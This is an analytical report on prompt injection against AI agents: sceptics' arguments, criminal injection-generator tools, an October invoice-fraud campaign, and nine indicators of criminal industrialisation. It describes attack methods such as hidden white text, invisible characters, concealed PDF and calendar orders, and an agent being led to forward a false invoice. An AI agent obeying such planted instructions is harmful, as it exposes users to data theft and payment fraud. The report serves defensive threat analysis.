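Willison identified the danger of coding agents with excessive access before the Cline release, though the larger disaster he predicted has not happened. Lemmer-Webber accurately described a similar route, but deserves less credit because Cline was already an example.

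Google expects more prompt injection attempts because capable agents are more valuable targets and criminals can use AI to cut their costs. Proofpoint expects more criminals to attack AI systems as the number of applications worth attacking grows. Both explanations could hold even if criminals use only some of the methods that researchers demonstrate.

### The sceptics' case

The security blogger chasepd argues that most harmful prompt injections are "a traditional security vulnerability masquerading as a prompt injection issue". One example resembles the $1 Chevrolet:

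1. A dealer gives its chatbot a tool for selling cars. The tool needs the car's number, the quantity and the price.
2. A visitor persuades the chatbot that the price is $1, and the chatbot passes this figure to the dealer's server.
3. The server accepts the price and lets the visitor check out.

The server should have looked up the price itself. If it accepts any price it receives, a visitor could send it the same request without using the chatbot. Similarly, an assistant that shows one customer another customer's data should never have had access to that data. Schulhoff partly agrees, writing that most injection flaws he sees come from poor security practices, such as loose permissions.

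David C recommends a rule that can test this argument: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The table applies the rule to four attacks, the last of which is an example from Schulhoff.

| Attack | Would the rule have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Cline | Yes. A stranger who opens an issue has no right to install software on Cline's build machine. |
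| Grok's wallet | Yes, if Bankr had treated Grok's reply as text from the stranger who prompted it. |
| Bunq's assistant | Only partly. The false login request could not have mentioned the customer's other transactions, but it could still have appeared. |
| An email assistant that forwards work messages to a colleague | Yes, but the assistant could no longer do its job. |

The sceptics therefore have a good explanation for the clearest losses so far, but their argument is weaker for assistants that need broad powers to be useful. In Schulhoff's example, the user asks the assistant to read the day's emails and forward some of them. The assistant needs permission both to read and to send, and a malicious email could exploit that combination. Gartner advises companies to avoid any use that combines sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication, which would rule out many email assistants.

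A more elaborate design might help. Schulhoff wrote that this attack would defeat CaMeL, a defence that restricts what an agent can do, but corrected the claim in February 2026. David C, however, argues that designers can only reduce the risk, because the model is "inherently confusable". A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Always asking the user before an agent uses a tool, an ordinary remedy that chasepd recommends, is also less dependable than it sounds. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, which Willison describes, each session included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic alternative, which it said would have blocked 89% of such commands. But even if three times as many testers had refused, most would still have approved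 the command.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggests that excessive permissions are also common. Even if prompt injection is only the trigger, it can do damage wherever an agent has too much access. SQL injection could also do more harm when a database account had unnecessary privileges, but the thieves still needed the injection.

The sceptics are right that companies could prevent many attacks with familiar controls, but companies may not use them. chasepd also makes exceptions for AI browsers and for coding agents that open untrusted projects with automatic access to private code. As more people adopt these products, the exceptions will cover more of the agents in use.

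### Where forecasts go wrong

A forecast that criminals will use an attack has to explain how they would earn more from it than from phishing or stolen passwords. Forecasters often assume instead that criminals will use an attack because it is possible. The Morris II paper pointed to the growing connections between AI systems, which could help a worm spread but do not show who would profit from it.

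Mistaking attempts for successes, as AI News did when it covered Google's search, also gives forecasters a false picture of current crime. Google's malicious category grew by 32% in three months. At that rate it would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), but nothing would be stolen if all the attempts still failed.

The researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison quotes, warns that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". The results of a public challenge in 2026 could easily be misread in this way. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant and extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed.

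If those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 0.05% (3 ÷ 6,000). But the assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, which did badly in Anthropic's browser tests when it had no safeguards. The two tests used different tasks and defences, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they do show why thousands of failed attempts by volunteers are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

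A narrow test can also mislead because a defence may do well against prompt injection and still leave the user exposed to a closely related attack. Before Anthropic made its automatic approval system the default for most Claude Code plans in August, its employee Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Rehberger then reported an attack that usually got past the system. Claude unpacked an archive and ran code that unexpectedly loaded a malicious file from the archive. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude had not followed any planted instructions.

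A long quiet period does not by itself make a disaster more likely, although Willison introduced his January forecast by saying "we're due" one. The risk rises if people respond to the quiet by giving agents more access and checking them less, which is the behaviour Willison and Rehberger were warning about.

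## Signs that would show criminals are industrialising prompt injection

If criminals turn prompt injection into a business, large losses will be one of the last signs to appear in public records. Thieves broke into Heartland and other companies through SQL injection in 2007, but US prosecutors did not charge Albert Gonzalez over those thefts until 2009. Loss totals and prosecutions can confirm a crime wave after it has happened. A leading indicator is an observable change that should appear before large losses do.

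The most useful indicators are signs of organisation, because that is the main difference between an industrial trade and a run of clever thefts. In an industrial trade, one person writes the tool, another sends the emails and a third moves the money. Sellers provide updates and support for their tools. A gang can repeat a campaign on new victims with small changes, and can cash out reliably enough to plan on the income.

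Criminals already have much of this for other kinds of crime. The seller who announced Leak Bazaar, the marketplace for stolen files, had written more than 400 forum posts over four years and received more than 600 positive reactions, according to Sophos. Some forums also have arbitration sections where members can complain about a seller. Anyone with a working injection tool could therefore find buyers quickly.

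### The tools on sale in July

Proofpoint found four kinds of injection generator on closed criminal forums, with prices starting at about $150 a month. Tarre (2026) covered the findings on 30 July in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. The table describes the samples and what an agent would have to do for each to succeed.

| Generator | Sample | What the agent would have to do |
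|---|---|---|
| Email | A request for financial data, with more instructions in white text on a white background | Find the files and upload them |
| PDF | A plain non-disclosure agreement, with an order in the file's code to email out every spreadsheet | Read text that the page doesn't display, then send attachments |
| Calendar invitation | A meeting agenda containing an order to upload data and delete the instruction | Upload files and edit the calendar |
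| Web page | An advertisement with an order to steal passwords, hidden in the text description of an image | Open files on the user's computer and send out their contents |

Attackers have few ways to plant text on sites that people trust, and the web page generator could give them another. Proofpoint says criminals plan to put payloads in advertisements that load inside other pages. If an advertising network accepted such an advertisement, its payload could reach agents visiting reputable sites without the attackers having to hack those sites.

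The advertisements are evidence of supply, but not of sales or successful attacks. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and had not seen hidden-text attacks "executed with regularity or at large scale".

A seller could even make money from tools that never work. A hundred subscribers paying $150 a month would bring in $180,000 a year, about as much as the thief took from Grok's wallet before returning most of it. Earlier AI products for criminals were often poor. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes the early trade in jailbreak prompts as noisy and unverified, and says many of the prompts didn't work. The security company Bitsight found some prompts from 2023 still in circulation.

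### August to December 2026

Criminals are talking more about AI agents and prompt injection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP (a standard way of connecting agents to tools) rose by 67% in total. Because the figure combines all three subjects, much of this talk may have been about using agents for hacking rather than prompt injection.

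Forum talk is also a poor measure of crime. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over the same months, probably in part because of police takedowns and moves to closed channels. Some later coverage adds no new evidence. For example, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) discussed Proofpoint's tools again in November but relied on the July findings.

An invoice fraud campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October is more informative. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes how it was meant to work:

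1. A company's financial controller receives an invoice for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity firm. The email appears to come from the controller's own chief executive or a co-founder, and includes invented earlier replies and a 10% discount that is about to expire.
2. The email also contains an instruction in characters that mail programs don't display. It tells an AI agent to forward the message and its PDF to an address at the same company.
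3. If the agent obeys, the invoice may reach the accounts payable department from a colleague's mailbox. A member of staff or an automated system might then pay it.

The attacker had apparently researched the targets and created a separate forwarding address for each. In Sublime's tests, some models never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary and others recognised it as an injection. Trent reports no losses and does not say how many companies received the emails, so the campaign is at stage three.

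It is still the clearest sign so far that payment fraudsters are trying to hijack agents. The phishing emails that Mascellino covered earlier that month could succeed if an assistant wrote a misleading summary, whereas this payload required an agent to act. The action was small and routine, so a user might well have allowed the agent to do it without asking. The criminals also needed no new way to collect the money, because the victim would pay a false invoice as in any other invoice fraud.

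The campaign was unusual for Sublime. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections the company saw were attempts to fool AI security tools. Bertiger and Wescott wrote in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* that the kind that makes headlines made up less than 1%. They expected attacks on agents that manage mailboxes to stay rare until such agents were common.

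### Nine indicators

The table lists the indicators roughly in the order they will probably appear. The thresholds are judgements, set high enough that a single hobbyist or sensational news report would be unlikely to cross them.

| Indicator | Reading in early December 2026 | Level that would count as a change | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals reuse published research payloads | The October emails used a known hiding technique, but there is little sign of anyone copying whole attacks | One distinctive payload in messages from three unrelated criminal senders | Researchers testing their own systems |
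| Attackers test payloads on named agents | About one in five of the 43 hidden attacks on GitHub named an agent's real tools or output fields | Several versions of a payload, each adjusted to the same product's responses | Someone working towards a bug bounty |
| Injection tools keep their buyers | Prices from about $150 a month, no known renewals or independent reviews | Six months on sale, with updates and reviews from established buyers who describe results | Reviews from the seller's friends |
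| One group runs a payload on many sites | 11 sites linked to the fake-licence operator | 50 sites that send money or data to the same place | Site owners copying a joke |
| Scam wallets receive many small payments from agents | No confirmed case | 100 payments at the price a page demands, from at least 50 owners, some of whom confirm that an agent paid | The operator paying themselves, or human victims |
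| Brokers resell access to hijacked agents | Stolen AI keys and accounts for sale, but no known trade in hijacked agents | Three established brokers selling access to particular companies' agents | Sales of stolen AI keys |
| Investigators see repeated cases | A few unrelated cases | Two companies each report five losses in three months, with logs | Malware that uses AI, as in the Nx attack |
| Insurers change their terms or pay claims | No known published total of prompt injection claims | An insurer reports at least ten paid claims | A broad exclusion for anything involving AI |
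| Official crime statistics add a category | No known separate count | A full year of figures for thefts through manipulated AI systems | A category covering all fraud that uses AI |

**Reuse of research.** Copying a published payload takes less work than inventing one, so criminals should start doing it early. Copying would be a stronger sign if they targeted products that were still vulnerable, because sending an old payload to a patched product may only mean that the sender hasn't kept up.

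**Tests on named agents** would be one sign, because a criminal who expects to make money from an agent has a reason to practise on it. But a single odd payload can be misleading. Scholten and Filar found a phishing email containing what looked like data about open tabs in Microsoft's Edge browser. They interpret it as an attempt to make an AI scanner overlook the phishing. But the passage begins "don't use style very old html editors skip this", which reads like a request for help with formatting, so the phisher may have pasted in part of a conversation with an AI assistant by mistake.

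**Prices, renewals and reviews.** A falling price could mean that sellers are competing for many buyers, or that nobody is buying. Renewals are more informative, because a criminal who has used a tool for a month has some idea whether it makes money. Outsiders rarely see renewals, but a leak can reveal them. A 2026 breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, exposed data on roughly 19,000 users, including payment details and subscription tiers. A similar leak from a seller of injection tools would be much better evidence of demand than more advertisements. Reviews are easier to fake, and Sophos saw forum members quickly endorse two sellers of AI access who were new to the markets.

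One sign would be a gang copying its payload to dozens of sites, so that it no longer depends on one page attracting the right agent. The copies would have to serve the same criminal, and a shared payment account would be better evidence of that than shared wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions a widespread payload that Forcepoint thought might be a test to find vulnerable AI systems. Such a test would be preparation for crime, but neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

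**Regular small payments from agents** would be the most direct sign that a fake licence or similar scam had become profitable. But a scammer who wanted to advertise a tool could send their own wallet 100 payments of $3 and lose only the transaction fees. The threshold therefore requires some of the agents' owners to confirm the payments. For card payments, the payment company would have to publish the figures.

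One sign would be a market in hijacked agents, where people who are good at injection sell to people who are good at theft. Such a market would also suggest that attackers could keep control of an agent for days, since an injection that lasts for one task leaves nothing to sell. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* reports growing criminal interest in coding agents and stolen AI assets, but the examples so far are not hijacked agents. A hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, for instance, runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. These keys let criminals use the models at the owners' expense, but don't give them access to the owners' mailboxes.

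A company that investigates break-ins for many clients can notice when several have received the same payload. The record of each case should include the text the model read, the action it took and the resulting loss.

Insurers have a reason to find the cause of a loss before paying a claim, and they learn of losses that victims never publicise. Paid claims for prompt injection would be much stronger evidence than policies that exclude AI losses, because an insurer may add an exclusion either after paying many claims or because it has too little data to set a price. A lower premium for a particular safeguard, such as approving payments on a separate device, would suggest that the insurer had seen enough cases to know what helps. Injections can still be missing from claims data if victims report the losses as ordinary payment fraud.

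**Crime statistics.** The FBI's crime categories for 2025 included account takeover and payment fraud by impersonation, and a theft through an injected agent could easily be recorded under either. A separate category for prompt injection would depend on victims knowing that it was involved. There would also be a delay, since the FBI published its 2025 figures in 2026, and on the same schedule thefts from early 2027 would not appear until 2028.

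### Which signs are hardest to fake

From hardest to easiest to fake, the indicators rank roughly as follows:

1. Repeated investigations with logs, because several victims and companies would have to be wrong or lying.
2. Paid insurance claims, because the insurer loses money.
3. Official statistics, which are hard to forge but can contain many misclassified complaints.
4. Small payments that agents' owners have confirmed.
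5. Resale through brokers whose reputations would suffer if buyers complained.
6. Repeated tests on a named agent, which take time and skill.
7. One payload on many sites, which costs little more than the web addresses.
8. Reuse of research payloads, which anyone can copy.
9. Advertisements and reviews, unless a leak reveals real customers.

The indicators that provide stronger evidence should mostly appear later, so an early warning will usually rest on weak evidence. Repeated tests of injections on a named agent may be the best compromise between early warning and strong evidence, because they should begin before the thefts and the companies that run the agents can see them in their records. An AI company could publish how many accounts it had closed for practising injections on its products, and how many of those belonged to researchers.

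### Why more payloads are weak evidence

A count of payloads can rise sharply without any attempt to hijack an AI system. Microsoft (2026) built a search for emails containing invisible characters from the same set that the October invoice campaign later used. The search flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. But the messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for AI. A phishing campaign was putting an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them. The high volumes lasted about three months, with pauses at weekends.

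An earlier version of the search picked up emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. Other security alerts have a similar problem. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June, but that 94.1% were noise.

Companies also define prompt injection differently. Bertiger and Wescott count hidden text from an Adidas newsletter and a romance novel as indirect prompt injection, because scammers had added it so that AI filters would classify their emails as harmless. Neither text contained an instruction, so neither would count under the usual definition. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for attempts to make an agent act and "indirect" for attempts to mislead a security system. A rise in Sublime's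 "indirect" injections would therefore mean more filter evasion.

Even an accurate count of payloads measures attempts rather than income. If criminals send 10,000 payloads and 1% work, they commit 100 thefts. If better models then cut the success rate to 0.1% and criminals respond by sending 100,000 payloads, the count rises tenfold but the number of thefts stays the same.

### What would justify calling it stage five

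The evidence for stage five, repeated crime for profit, would be strong enough if all of the following appeared within about six months:

- at least ten victims with losses that logs or payment records tie to an injection
- at least three groups, with different accounts for collecting the money
- a tool or payload that links cases from more than one group
- proceeds that the thieves kept, rather than returned or lost to frozen accounts
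- confirmation from at least two investigating organisations that did not rely on each other's reports

These numbers are also judgements, and ten victims would be a small industry. More advertisements, more detected payloads and new insurance exclusions would not be enough even together, however large the increases, because all three can happen when people merely expect a crime wave. A single theft, even one as large as the Binance theft, would not be enough either, because it would be the work of one group.

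Stage five could begin without a new kind of criminal market if other payment fraud gangs copied the hidden forwarding instruction from the October invoice campaign, or bought a generator that writes it. Mail logs would then show agents at several companies forwarding false invoices, and bank records would show staff paying them. Victims might report every case as ordinary invoice fraud, so an investigator would have to check the original emails for hidden text to connect the cases.
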